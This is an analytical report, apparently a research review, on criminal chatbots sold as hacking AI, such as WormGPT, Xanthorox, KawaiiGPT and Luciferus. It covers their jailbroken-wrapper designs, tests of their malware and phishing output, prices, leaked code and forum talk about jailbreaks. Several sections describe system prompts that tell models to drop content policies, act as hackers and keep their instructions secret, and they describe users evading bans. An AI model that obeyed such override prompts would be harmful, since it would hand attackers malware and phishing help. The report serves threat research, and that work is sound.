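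OpenAI offered a replacement that it had trained in a similar way, so a seller could have switched models with a small change to the code. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that cutting off a supplier shuts a wrapper down permanently. Later sellers also had more suppliers. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, for example, describes a 2025 tool that ran on Grok.

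XXXGPT's demonstration copy, hosted on Poe, broke the platform's rules against illegal activity, yet it stayed online throughout the months the researchers watched it, from July 2023 to March 2024. The chance that a provider would detect and stop an offender seems to have been low here, even for an openly advertised product.

### Four measures of quality

The researchers tested the products with 31 requests taken from the sellers' own advertisements, which often included screenshots of a chatbot at work. This choice should have favoured the sellers, who presumably advertised tasks that their products did well. Of the requests, 21 were for malicious code in Python, C or C++, five were for phishing emails and five were for phishing pages. The researchers submitted each request to every service three times.

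The researchers scored the answers on four measures:

- Format: whether the answer contained any code, email or web page at all, as requested.
- Compilability or validity: whether code passed a syntax check and compiled, meaning that a computer could translate it into a runnable program. For a phishing page, the test was whether it displayed properly in Chrome and Firefox.
- Readability: whether an email scored 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs.
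- Evasion: whether an answer that had passed the earlier checks also got past detectors. The researchers used VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus programs, for code and web pages, and a commercial spam filter for emails.

There was no clear link between the chatbots' price and quality. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, and 5% of its responses contained compilable code, the lowest share. EscapeGPT had the highest share, 67%, and cost about $65 a month. DarkGPT also did well at malicious code and charged less than a dollar for 50 messages. WolfGPT, which had a single price of $150, was the best at phishing emails despite using a weaker model than GPT-3.5.

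XXXGPT and EscapeGPT ran on the same model, so the model doesn't explain the gap between XXXGPT's 5% and EscapeGPT's 67%. The jailbreaks might, because a poor one leaves the model refusing or rambling. If the researchers tested XXXGPT's demonstration copy, that may also have lowered its score. The samples are also small. The researchers made each of 21 coding requests three times, so each service produced at most 63 answers, and 5% is about three programs. The maximum was 15 for emails and 15 for web pages.

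"Compilable" is also a modest standard, since a program can compile and still do nothing useful, or do something other than what the user asked for. None of the four measures shows that the code would harm anyone, which makes the evasion scores hard to interpret. A virus scanner may raise no alarm because it missed a clever attack or because the code wasn't dangerous. When the researchers tested two open-weight models directly, every program that compiled also got past VirusTotal, so the scan added no information beyond the compile rate. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that at least one service reached 67% or more on evasion in each of the three tasks, while most stayed below 30%.

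The direct tests indicate roughly what a user could have got for free. Pygmalion-13B wrote compilable code in 47% of its responses, and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored in 17%. Both wrote readable emails, but the spam filter caught all of Pygmalion's and most of Luna's, and neither model produced a working phishing page. The older OpenAI models did better at all three tasks. FreedomGPT performed much like Luna, and its customers were paying $10 per 100 messages for the output of a model they could have downloaded.

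The services that relied on GPT-3.5 also competed with free jailbreaks published online. Lin and colleagues found 96 of these that still worked on GPT-3.5 and compared the resulting code with code from the criminal services, scoring similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. For the five services whose live output they compared, the average score was 0.20 to 0.26 against the free jailbreaks and 0.17 to 0.19 against the other services. These differences are small, but one pair of programs was identical except for the comments. For a user who could find a published jailbreak, a paid service probably added almost no value.

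The researchers did not give the same tasks to the best model of the day, with or without its refusals, or to people using a search engine. The study therefore doesn't show whether a compile rate of 67% was close to the best alternative or far behind it. The researchers also did not let anyone correct the chatbot's mistakes. A user with some skill would paste the error message back and ask for another attempt, which might have produced better results from the same service.

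### Exploits for known flaws

The researchers also asked the nine services for exploits that targeted particular published flaws, which is closer to what someone refused hacking help might want. Two of the flaws, both in the call-centre program VICIdial, allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run commands hidden in ordinary input. The services generated 50 programs for these two flaws, of which 22 compiled. None of the 22 changed VICIdial's database or revealed anything from it.

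The preprint had reported a more alarming result. At that stage the researchers could not obtain the vulnerable version of VICIdial, so they tried the code on WebGoat, a training website that is insecure by design. Seven programs succeeded, or 5.6% of the 125 responses to requests about five flaws. XXXGPT had written six of them, even though it had the lowest compile rate in the general test. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, 39 programs compiled, and the seven that succeeded did not exploit the specific flaws the researchers had named. Success on WebGoat therefore does not show that the code would work against the product it was meant to attack.

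Part of the difficulty was that public descriptions of a flaw often omit exactly where in the software an attacker must send input, and the chatbots did not supply this detail. One of the more complete answers, from XXXGPT, included attack code for a flaw in a Siemens product, but the user still had to write the part that communicates with the device.

The Metasploit toolkit has a working module for several SQL injection flaws in VICIdial, and Lin and colleagues list its documentation among their references. An offender who searched for a ready-made tool would therefore have done better than a customer of the nine services, which produced 22 programs that did not work. The test covered only two flaws and a few dozen programs, so it cannot give a general success rate, but it suggests that, for well-known flaws in 2023, these chatbots were a poorer substitute than a search engine.

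### Phishing emails and 83 readers

The chatbots looked strongest at phishing, since even weak language models write fluent prose. To test whether the emails would fool anyone, the researchers gave 83 people a questionnaire that asked which of a mixture of messages were phishing. One generated email claimed to come from Tesla's customer support and urged the reader to log in within 24 hours. Participants recognised 78% of the generated phishing emails and 69% of older ones written by people.

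Respondents also wrongly called harmless messages phishing in 93 of 250 cases (37%, although the paper reports 39.2%). Some of their correct answers must therefore reflect a general tendency to suspect phishing, which the questionnaire itself would have encouraged. People reading their email at work are less alert, so the 78% can't be used to estimate how many real recipients would recognize such a message as phishing.

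The comparison between the two kinds of phishing is more reliable, because the same readers were equally suspicious of both. It provides no evidence that the chatbots wrote more convincing emails than human criminals did. The chatbots could still have helped an offender who writes poor English or wants many versions quickly, but the study did not measure either benefit.

Lin and colleagues then looked for traces of the chatbots' output in actual attacks. They found no earlier submissions of the generated malicious code to VirusTotal. They also compared the generated phishing with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages from after November 2022. The closest email scored 0.64 and the closest page 0.84 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, both below the 0.9 they had set as the threshold for a match.

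This search was very unlikely to succeed. VirusTotal recognises a previously submitted file by its fingerprint, which changes if even one character in the file changes, and a language model rarely writes the same program twice. The email collection was also tiny, with only 71 emails. The search would have produced much the same result whether customers had used these tools to attack nobody or a great many people. The study has no other evidence about victims.

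### Prices and WormGPT's income

The services cost from about $5 to $199. Lin and colleagues compare this with the Charybdis worm, conventional malware on sale for $399, and conclude that the chatbots were cheaper. But the products are not really alike, because the worm is finished software and a chatbot subscription buys a month of attempts at writing malware. At the rates in this study, many of those attempts would not compile.

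The researchers also suggest that sellers charged more for specially trained models than for jailbreaks, and they give EscapeGPT as an example of one of the trained models. But their traffic records show that EscapeGPT used GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak, so if its buyers paid a premium, they paid it for the claim of special training.

For WormGPT, the researchers could estimate income as well as price. They found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that the seller used for payments, and added up the incoming payments from each currency's public records. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the two addresses received $28,325. According to the preprint, $26,783 came from 27 Bitcoin payments and $1,542 from 57 Ethereum payments.

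The average Bitcoin payment was therefore about $990, far more than the price of a monthly subscription. Krebs on Security reported that WormGPT licences sold for €500 to €5,000, so a few dozen large purchases may account for most of the money. The average Ethereum payment was only $27, less than half the lowest monthly price. Lin and colleagues say they checked that the amounts matched the sellers' prices, but this is hard to reconcile with the Ethereum figures.

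WormGPT's creator closed it on 8 August, but the payments continued for another five weeks. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have gone to a copycat or to a shop with nothing to deliver. The total may even include payments from people who, like the researchers, never received access. The payments show that a few dozen buyers were willing to spend several hundred dollars each on an unrestricted chatbot in the summer of 2023, but not how many of them got a working product or used it on anyone.

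## Tests and a leak of criminal chatbots in 2025 and 2026

The Indiana researchers paid for WormGPT in 2023 but never received it. Analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies later examined the leaked source code of a service with the same name. They describe the service in *AI and Cybersecurity 2027*, a study they carried out with ITMO University in St Petersburg.

### The source code of one WormGPT

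Vedomosti reports that the service ran on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Mistral released that model in September 2023, a few weeks after the original WormGPT closed, so this was one of the later services that reused the name. According to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, the service used its system prompt, the standing instructions added to each request, to tell the model to play an AI without restrictions. The model then based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity.

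The seller had advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for ways to connect to a computer over a network, and polymorphic viruses, which change their own code to get past antivirus programs. The analysts found that neither function existed. Instead, the service restated public material.

The service had more than 4,000 registered accounts, and about 200 of them, or 5%, had paid. The rest may have tried it once or never used it, so 4,000 is a poor measure of how many customers it had. The creator of the original WormGPT also counted about 200 paying customers in 2023.

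Source code is better evidence than a test purchase. A buyer usually has to ask the chatbot which model it uses, and the answer may be wrong. A feature that fails during a test may be temporarily broken, but the code shows whether anyone wrote that feature.

The leak covers only one service, and neither newspaper identifies the seller or says how old the code was. The leak also provides little evidence of how useful the answers were. A small model with a collection of security articles might well explain known techniques to a beginner, but customers had paid for a tool that could scan networks and write evasive malware.

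### Finding out what the other services run on

Simonovich's tests of two other WormGPTs, both Telegram bots, appeared in June 2025. He had to use jailbreaks to make the bots disclose their models and system prompts. The bot sold by "keanu" answered that it ran on Grok, xAI's model. A few days later, it revealed a system prompt with instructions to bypass Grok's safeguards. A few days after that, Simonovich got a different prompt, to which the seller had added instructions not to reveal it.

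The second bot, sold by "xzin0vich", had a system prompt that forbade it to answer as the standard Mixtral, another open-weight model from Mistral. The bot also gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. The prompt is the stronger evidence, because a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral in hidden instructions to a different model. The technical details are weaker evidence because language models are often wrong about their own design, and Mixtral's is public. Simonovich also thinks the seller probably trained the model further on illicit data, but neither the prompt nor the technical details support that.

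Only one of these identifications has been confirmed by the model's owner. Xanthorox, a chatbot openly advertised on darknet forums since February 2025, supposedly ran on its creator's own models and servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, who analyzed it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, easily obtained its system prompt, which was full of instructions to disregard moral limits. They wondered why anyone would need to jailbreak their own model. When they asked the chatbot what it was, its answers repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which only Google hosts. They informed Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of the company's policies.

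Google did not say which version of Gemini Xanthorox used, or whether it had noticed the misuse before Trend Micro contacted it. Sancho and colleagues inferred Gemini Pro 1.0 from the chatbot's claimed limit on how much text it could handle at once, which is weak evidence. They also say the service may have switched between several models.

Security companies disagree about KawaiiGPT, a free program that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2025. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, tested it alongside WormGPT 4 in November 2025 and introduced both as purpose-built malicious models, but didn't establish what either ran on. WormGPT 4's developers would not say whether they had trained a model or were using a jailbreak, and Unit 42 left open whether KawaiiGPT used a custom model, as claimed. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, describe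 KawaiiGPT as a wrapper that relies on existing models, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. Their account is more specific and fits what testers found in the other services.

Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models on dedicated criminal servers at the end of 2025. But *Weaponized AI*, published in January 2026 by Group-IB, another security company, describes a market of proprietary, self-hosted models and lists Xanthorox (misspelled "Xantrox") as one of them. Google's confirmation contradicts that entry.

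Some newer services, though, may host models that their sellers did not build. The sellers of Nytheon AI claim an 80-billion-parameter "hybrid" that blends DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama models and runs on their own machines. *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (Simonovich, 2025) describes a platform of several uncensored models. Putting existing models behind one website does not combine them into a new, larger model. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, Nytheon had a long system prompt with instructions to ignore content policies and behave like a hacker.

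Luciferus may be another hosted open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026 as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Sophos is right, no provider can cut the service off as Google could with Xanthorox.

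### What the testers asked for

The testers mostly made a few simple requests and looked at the replies. SOCRadar used cryptocurrency to buy its WormGPT from a public website and had access through a Telegram bot within an hour (SOCRadar, *WormGPT*, 2026).

| Chatbot and tester | Requests | Result | Did the tester describe running the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two WormGPTs, Simonovich | Phishing email; script to collect Windows login details | Both complied | No |
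| WormGPT 4, Unit 42 | Script to encrypt PDF files; ransom note | Complied | No |
| KawaiiGPT, Unit 42 | Phishing email; scripts to reach another computer and steal emails; ransom note | Complied | No |
| Xanthorox, Sancho and colleagues | Program to launch concealed code; tool to disguise JavaScript; help with recent flaws | Wrote both programs but did not know the flaws | No |
| Website-sold WormGPT, SOCRadar | Keyloggers, phishing page, ransomware | Complied, but the ransomware hardly worked | Not in any detail |
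| Luciferus, Sophos | Simple remote-access trojan | Source code with an explanation in Russian | No; Sophos said it had not run it |

These tests show that the chatbots will answer requests for hacking help, but give much less evidence that they do so competently. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4's encryption script "functional" but doesn't describe testing it, and a caption in the same report calls the script "rudimentary". Sophos was more careful and concluded only that Luciferus would answer a direct request for malware, as advertised.

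Sancho and colleagues give the most favourable assessment of any code. They found both of Xanthorox's programs readable, well commented and effective, and thought an attacker could use them directly or build on them. They are experienced malware researchers, so their judgement carries some weight even though they reported no trial. But the programs were short, standard components, and the researchers had written detailed specifications for them, most of which a beginner would not know to ask for.

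SOCRadar was less impressed, judging the experience "mediocre at best" overall. Its first request produced a keylogger (a program that records what someone types), which SOCRadar says is easy to find on the web. The phishing page arrived as raw code because Telegram could not display it.

Even a perfect score on these tasks would be weak evidence that a model can help someone break into a computer, because attackers encrypt files and record keystrokes after they get in. KawaiiGPT's script for reaching another computer logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have valid login details. Unit 42 concedes that the script adds nothing very new.

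Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox about fairly recent vulnerabilities, the only test close to the kind of exploit request that other models refuse. Xanthorox had no information on them and offered no help in planning an attack. It could not look anything up either, because its switch for internet access produced an error message whenever they turned it on. They suggest that the creator avoided such features because Google might have noticed them. A penetration tester or offender who paid the $300 monthly fee would have got no help with an exploit for a flaw from the previous month.

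Researchers in the 2023 study repeated their requests and compiled the code, but the later testers each published only a handful of successes, which don't show how often a chatbot fails. None of the later testers gave the same tasks to a free open-weight model, so they could not tell whether the paid service was any better.

The newer chatbots may still write better code than those of 2023, since they can run on newer models. Nobody has shown how much better, and the improvement would come from the companies that built those models. Sancho and colleagues found that Xanthorox's additional training seemed only to remove its restrictions and give it a flirtatious, menacing personality. They detected no added technical knowledge.

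### Prices and customer numbers

Advertised prices range from free to $1,000 a month, the highest figure Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE gave Vedomosti. User numbers are harder to compare because some sources count registrations, while others count payments, chat members or database records.

| Service | Price | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT with leaked code | Not reported for this service | Over 4,000 accounts, about 200 paid | Vedomosti |
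| WormGPT from xzin0vich | Not reported | About 7,500 Telegram members | Simonovich |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | 571 Telegram subscribers | Unit 42 |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | Over 500 registered, by its creator's count; 180 Telegram members | Unit 42 |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month; advanced package $2,500 a year | Not reported | Sancho and colleagues |
| Luciferus | $35, $55 or $75 a month on the forum; $22, $34.75 or $47.14 on its website | Not reported | Help Net Security |
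| wormgpt.ai | Not reported | Over 19,000 records in an alleged leak | SOCRadar |
| At least three vendors together | $30 to $200 a month | "Likely" over 1,000 | Group-IB |

A Telegram channel costs nothing to join, and its members can include researchers, journalists and people waiting for a free trial. If xzin0vich's 7,500 members paid at the same rate as account holders in the leaked service, he would have had about 375 customers. This is only an illustration, because joining a channel takes even less commitment than registering an account.

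The largest number, 19,000 user records, comes from what a BreachForums user said was the customer database of wormgpt.ai, which he posted in February 2026. It reportedly included email addresses, subscription records and payment data. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the operators had not confirmed the breach but that a sample looked consistent with real records. Nobody has established a connection between these records and the 4,000 accounts that Positive Technologies reported, and the two may belong to different businesses with the same name. There is no published count of how many of the 19,000 records belong to paying customers.

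Group-IB's white paper says the vendors' customer base "likely exceeds" 1,000 users but does not explain how the company arrived at that number. Group-IB's press release and Vedomosti's account both repeat the figure without "likely". The white paper also gives two price ranges for these chatbots, $30 to $200 in the text and $50 to $200 in a table. The table lists Xanthorox at $300, which is above both ranges.

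Positive Technologies found general-purpose models on sale as hacking AI for $60 to $700, while Skulkin puts an ordinary subscription at $20 to $50 a month. The two ranges may not conflict, since press accounts of the Positive Technologies study do not give the period its prices cover. Prices on Luciferus's website are about a third lower than on the forum for each of the three subscription levels, which also have different names in the two places. Sophos could not explain the discrepancy.

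All this suggests a small trade. Adding the leaked service's 200 paying accounts to Group-IB's estimate gives little more than a thousand customers, and the two groups may overlap. The true total could be several times higher, since most sellers appear in no count, but the published figures aren't evidence of a mass market. Some sellers may also exaggerate their success. Ciancaglini and Sancho found a site using a variation of the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, which they suspected might be another deception.

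### Do these tools lower the barrier to crime?

Nearly all the security companies that tested the chatbots say the tools make crime accessible to less skilled people. Unit 42 makes the strongest claim, that malicious models give virtually anyone with an internet connection abilities that once required expertise. Group-IB says people without technical knowledge can now launch high-impact attacks at scale. Sophos reached a similar conclusion after a test, but it did not run the code.

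Unit 42 says a user with limited Python experience could easily extend KawaiiGPT's email-stealing script, but many novices have no Python experience. It also says the chatbot's ransom note and payment instructions free a novice to concentrate on breaching the target. The breach is the difficult part, and Unit 42 did not test whether either chatbot could help with it. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using these tools, but its report does not describe an attack by anyone who used them.

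Group-IB acknowledges that these models might not yet require completely new defensive strategies. Sancho and colleagues found Xanthorox somewhat underwhelming and advised readers to watch such tools rather than fear them. Ciancaglini and Sancho say the barrier to entry has "collapsed", yet they expect criminal AI to improve gradually rather than explosively during 2026.

Roman Reznikov, an analyst at Positive Technologies, disputes the claim about novices. In CNews' *Число техник кибератак с применением ИИ выросло вдвое с 2024 года* (2026), he says that professional groups and trained attackers benefit most from AI, which they use to automate and scale up parts of an attack. Rapid7 similarly thinks AI's main role in cybercrime is speeding up routine work. Reznikov was discussing AI in general, so his view doesn't rule out that a cheap chatbot helps some beginners, but it suggests that services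 that attract beginners may not be the source of most of the harm.

All of these companies sell protection against attacks, and several advertise it in the same reports. Unit 42 promotes its AI security assessment at the start and end of its report. Trend Micro recommends its own filter for detecting malicious requests, and Simonovich's list of precautions consists largely of Cato products. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what they observed than to their general statements about the threat, which go well beyond what a few successful requests show. It doesn't make their screenshots or price lists unreliable.

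The chatbots probably make some tasks easier for people who lack the skills. They can write a fluent phishing email for someone with poor English or a first draft of a script for someone who cannot program. But a free open-weight model without refusals can do both, so the effect does not depend on criminal chatbots.

### What a buyer gets for the money

Buyers pay partly for convenience, since a Telegram bot works on any phone. Nikita Pryamukhin, the malware analyst at Solar, told Vedomosti that some customers may not know free models exist and may think the seller's product is unique. He added that a dissatisfied buyer of a hacking tool is unlikely to ask the police for help recovering the money. Maxim Dolginin, of the Russian company Cloud.ru, likewise sees novice offenders as a natural target for fraud.

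But a convenient tool can be free. Unit 42 often had KawaiiGPT running on Linux in less than five minutes. If Ciancaglini and Sancho are right that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper, the user gets a large model without needing the hardware to run it, but the tool stops working if its creator loses access to the models.

The leaked WormGPT's hosting was worth little, because a good home computer can run Mistral-7B. A subscriber could have downloaded the same model for free and asked it to summarise the same public articles. Luciferus might offer better value if it really has 120 billion parameters, but Sophos could not verify its size.

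A service could also offer better answers than the models people can run themselves. Ciancaglini and Sancho argue that no uncensored model available for download could match the version of Gemini that Xanthorox used. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier inference that Xanthorox ran on Gemini Pro 1.0, from December 2023, since open-weight models had improved considerably by the end of 2025. The claim is more plausible if it ran on a newer Gemini. In that case, customers were paying for access to a frontier model and a working jailbreak, both of which Google could take away.

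Sellers also advertise anonymity, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) reports that forum users run open models themselves to avoid moderation, account bans and exposure. ReliaQuest also sees criminals turning to mainstream and uncensored open-weight models rather than dedicated criminal ones. A service that hosts its own model keeps a buyer's requests away from Google or OpenAI. A wrapper sends requests to such a company under the seller's account, which hides the buyer's name unless the seller discloses it.

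In either case, the seller can keep the buyer's requests, email address and payment details, and can leak them, as wormgpt.ai appears to have done. Someone who runs a model on their own computer does not have to give a seller any of this information.

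## What cybercrime forum users say about these tools

The intended customers of criminal chatbots discuss them on hacking forums, where they ask for access, compare results and complain. Hughes, Collier and Thomas analysed these discussions in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which they believe is the first study of AI adoption across whole criminal communities. They released it in March 2026 and later added posts up to July.

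The title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", AI agents would do most of the work of a criminal business, so one person could run what now takes a gang. "Vibercrime" is a smaller change, named after vibe coding, in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. Offenders would get some help with their code, but cybercrime would otherwise work much as before. The researchers found limited signs of both.

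### Choosing which threads to read

The threads come from CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. The researchers searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They then dropped everything from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, leaving 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

That number overstates how much forum users talked about AI. The search terms included "model" and "prompt", which can turn up in threads about phones or command lines. The researchers then used a program to group the threads by subject, which produced 122 topics. They judged 11 of these to be about AI, and never counted more than 100 threads a month in them. But the program also missed many threads, failing to assign a topic to 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

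Two researchers closely read 3,203 of the 97,895 threads. They chose 300 at random, spread over time and forums, and another 300 spread across the topics. A language model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603 after sorting all the threads into five categories, including one for people who said AI coding had helped them overcome a barrier and another for people who said it had changed how they worked.

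The study has no figure for how many novices AI has helped, because the labels that could have given a rough count of success stories were almost always wrong. The model put 106 threads in the category for overcoming a barrier and 244 in the one for changed practice, but the researchers found the errors when they read them. About 80% of the 2,603 threads the model had picked did concern AI, so the researchers ignored the labels and read all the threads as one sample.

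The threads the model chose also gave a misleading picture of the forums. They were longer and more detailed than the other threads, and mostly about AI coding, because that was what the researchers had asked for. The random threads showed other uses of AI that were far more common and that the model had missed.

This bias matters more for 2026. The extended collection has 175,290 threads up to 10 July, about 77,000 more than the first, and the researchers read 575 of them closely. The labelling model had picked 548 of those (95%), compared with 81% in the first sample. The 2026 findings therefore show what people said about AI coding more reliably than how common it was.

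### Requests for free copies

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums in the study. Many users responded by asking for free access, and others speculated at length about the future of AI crime. Some posted conversations to show that a chatbot would talk about illegal subjects, though mostly in very general terms.

Hughes and colleagues found "no significant evidence" that users had succeeded in using these chatbots to learn to hack or to build working tools. Many reviewers said the chatbots were not particularly useful, and people complained that they could not get usable code without a lot of expert guidance.

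Forum users also paid less attention to these products than the press did. Fewer than 25 threads discussed WormGPT at any time, and discussion of criminal chatbots overall has fallen since early 2024. These counts exclude customers who deal with a seller only on Telegram.

A decline in discussion is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers saw a similar decline in threads about mass-producing articles for websites, which they suggest happened because the methods had started to work. But users of article generators had first shared strategies and reported successes, while customers of criminal chatbots had not. The lack of reported successes is therefore much better evidence that the chatbots failed than the decline in discussion is.

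WormGPT's own developer agreed with the sceptics, both in his interview with Krebs and in his closing announcement in August 2023. In the announcement, which Sophos reproduces in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, he wrote that a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak would work as well or better. He blamed media attention for the closure, so he had a reason to play the product down. Hughes and colleagues quote what appears to be the same announcement, with the name removed and dated 2024, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence on this point.

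### From jailbreaks to offline models, and then to Claude

As interest in criminal chatbots fell, forum users turned to jailbreaking mainstream assistants. They had some early success, but after late 2024 they increasingly complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many said DeepSeek's models refused less than American ones.

Other forum users began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models that they ran on their own machines. These jailbreaks keep working because the developer cannot update a copy that someone has already downloaded. But users found the models slower and generally far less capable, and running them required expensive hardware.

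These forum threads are some of the most direct evidence that refusals push users to other tools. At least some users who could no longer jailbreak a hosted assistant switched to a substitute they considered worse. In the earlier inequality, this means s was above zero and users thought pS was well below pF. But the researchers followed threads rather than individual users, so they cannot say what share of refused users switched. Someone who gave up after a refusal would probably not have posted about it.

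*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) found the same complaint in forum threads from the first seven months of 2025. One user begged others to stop recommending local models, which he said would never have even 1% of the speed, power and depth of commercial ones. He was exaggerating, but other users also doubted that anyone could train a good malware-writing model on a single graphics card.

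Users of offline models also wanted privacy. According to Dupont and colleagues, forum members generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were actively cooperating with the police, and advised each other to remove identifying details from their requests. This weakens the argument that refusals backfire, because the more careful offenders already expect the provider to be watching, and some leave for that reason whether or not the assistant refuses them.

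Forum users began adopting Claude on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary programming that any business needs, criminal or not. An assistant would have little reason to refuse most of these requests, because they don't reveal what the code is for. Refusals therefore don't prevent much of what forum users now do with AI, or push much of it to other tools.

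Jailbreaks for the remaining requests became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that AI companies had been fairly successful in blocking the simple ones. AI did make inroads with cybercriminals, mainly as a programming tool for people who could already program, so the headline of the University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, no longer fits the 2026 findings very well.

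### The trade in accounts

Forum users also buy access to mainstream assistants from each other. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in chatbot accounts, and separate threads about reselling OpenAI credit appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release. In 2026 they saw a notable increase in scams, many of which falsely offered access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive plans.

Refusals do not seem to be the main reason for the trade in premium accounts. Many users were reaching their usage limits quickly and wanted a cheap premium account. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, one seller offered Google subscriptions for $80 each that normally cost $250 a month. Buyers who want a discount have not been driven away by refusals, so the number of accounts on sale would be a poor measure of how many people have been.

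Some users also asked for help evading bans, as forum members used to do for social media accounts. A banned person may therefore return to the same assistant under another name instead of moving to a worse model. If that is common, closing accounts prevents less harm than it appears to, although each return costs the offender some money and gives the provider another chance to detect them.

### Do refusals add useful friction?

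Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails, meaning any restrictions on a model's answers, make it meaningfully harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale. They admit this may seem surprising in a critical paper. Their conclusion deserves some extra weight because they are scornful of much of what the AI industry says about its products.

The researchers' main evidence is forum users' frustration with jailbreaks that stopped working within days. They also point to sellers who charged for fake nude images of real women. In 2023 one seller asked $1 for a single picture and $75 for 90. An unrestricted image generator would have made these pictures for almost nothing, so the restrictions must have been stopping some buyers from making the images themselves. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time to see how well restrictions work. Nobody has published a similar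 price series for hacking help.

The frustrated posts show that refusals slowed users down, but they don't show how many break-ins the refusals prevented. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' findings on criminal chatbots. If novices achieved almost nothing with chatbots that were supposed to refuse nothing, it isn't obvious what they would have achieved with a ChatGPT that refused less. Perhaps the criminal chatbots were weak, and a frontier model without refusals would have helped much more. The forum posts can't settle this, because few users had reliable access to such a model for long.

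The researchers argue that guardrails limit the volume of offending. They compare them to the repeated takedowns of booters, which also made it harder to take part. An offender who has to find a new jailbreak every week cannot easily build a large automated business that depends on it. The researchers accept that guardrails "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". Their evidence therefore supports using refusals to hold back casual users and mass production, but gives little reason to expect them to stop a skilled person who needs one working exploit.

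### Why novices gain so little

A novice who wants to attack someone can already find plenty of ready-made scripts and step-by-step methods on forums, which is easier than asking a chatbot to write code. Developers sell these scripts and methods, or give them away once they become less effective. Long before ChatGPT, beginners were running other people's tools with little idea of how they worked.

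A chatbot's first draft compares badly with a finished tool. If the code fails, the user has to work out why, and one forum member warned that without the basics "you won't know what part of the code broke". In 2023, Sophos found that unskilled users often could not get past ChatGPT's refusals, or got some code but could not understand its errors. Complaints from beginners in 2026 suggest that better models had not solved this problem.

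Experienced users got more out of AI. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts from the web to list the messages in an email account, and ChatGPT wrote a script that worked the first time. That was an ordinary programming task, and he knew what he wanted. Most of the positive stories came from people's day jobs or hobbies, where they used an assistant instead of searching for error messages and syntax.

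Forum users were less impressed by attempts to write malware. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, a more experienced member replied that work like this would make a threat analyst's job very easy. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, Sophos has since found several sellers who claim their tools automate malware coding. Many similar claims by sellers of criminal chatbots have turned out to be false.

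The marginal risk of an AI model helping a novice should therefore often be measured against what he could do with a ready-made script. But free scripts are often available for nothing because defenders have learned to stop them. If a frontier assistant could adapt a script to a particular target and correct its own mistakes, it would offer the novice something the forums do not, and refusing would matter more.

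Hughes and colleagues also argue that beginners do not want to learn from a machine. People learn hacking partly by joining a community, where they make friends and earn a reputation for skill. Several forums added chatbots or AI-written posts to revive interest, and many members resented them. One said he came to the forum for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere. The researchers think much of the talk about criminal chatbots was a shared pastime, like installing a penetration tester's operating system to feel like a hacker.

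This argument has a weakness, because the data covers only people who chose to join a forum. A teenager who learns alone from a chatbot has no need to join one, so he would not be counted. The researchers can show that AI has not replaced social learning among forum members, but not how many people now learn without any community.

### Where forum users did find AI useful

The forum users who got the most from AI were running scams and money-making schemes that didn't require hacking. They used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising revenue, to make social media bots look more human, and to chat with the victims of romance fraud. These businesses already relied on automation and earned very little from each page or message, so cheaper text helped. Users still described doing a lot of manual editing, and some complained that everyone else's AI content was reducing their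 earnings.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar divide on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum. They analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to a stage of the fraud business. AI was a common subject in communities where people discuss hacking and share techniques, but it rarely came up in those devoted to carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. Frequent talk about AI in a community may therefore be a poor guide to what offenders use when they commit the crime.

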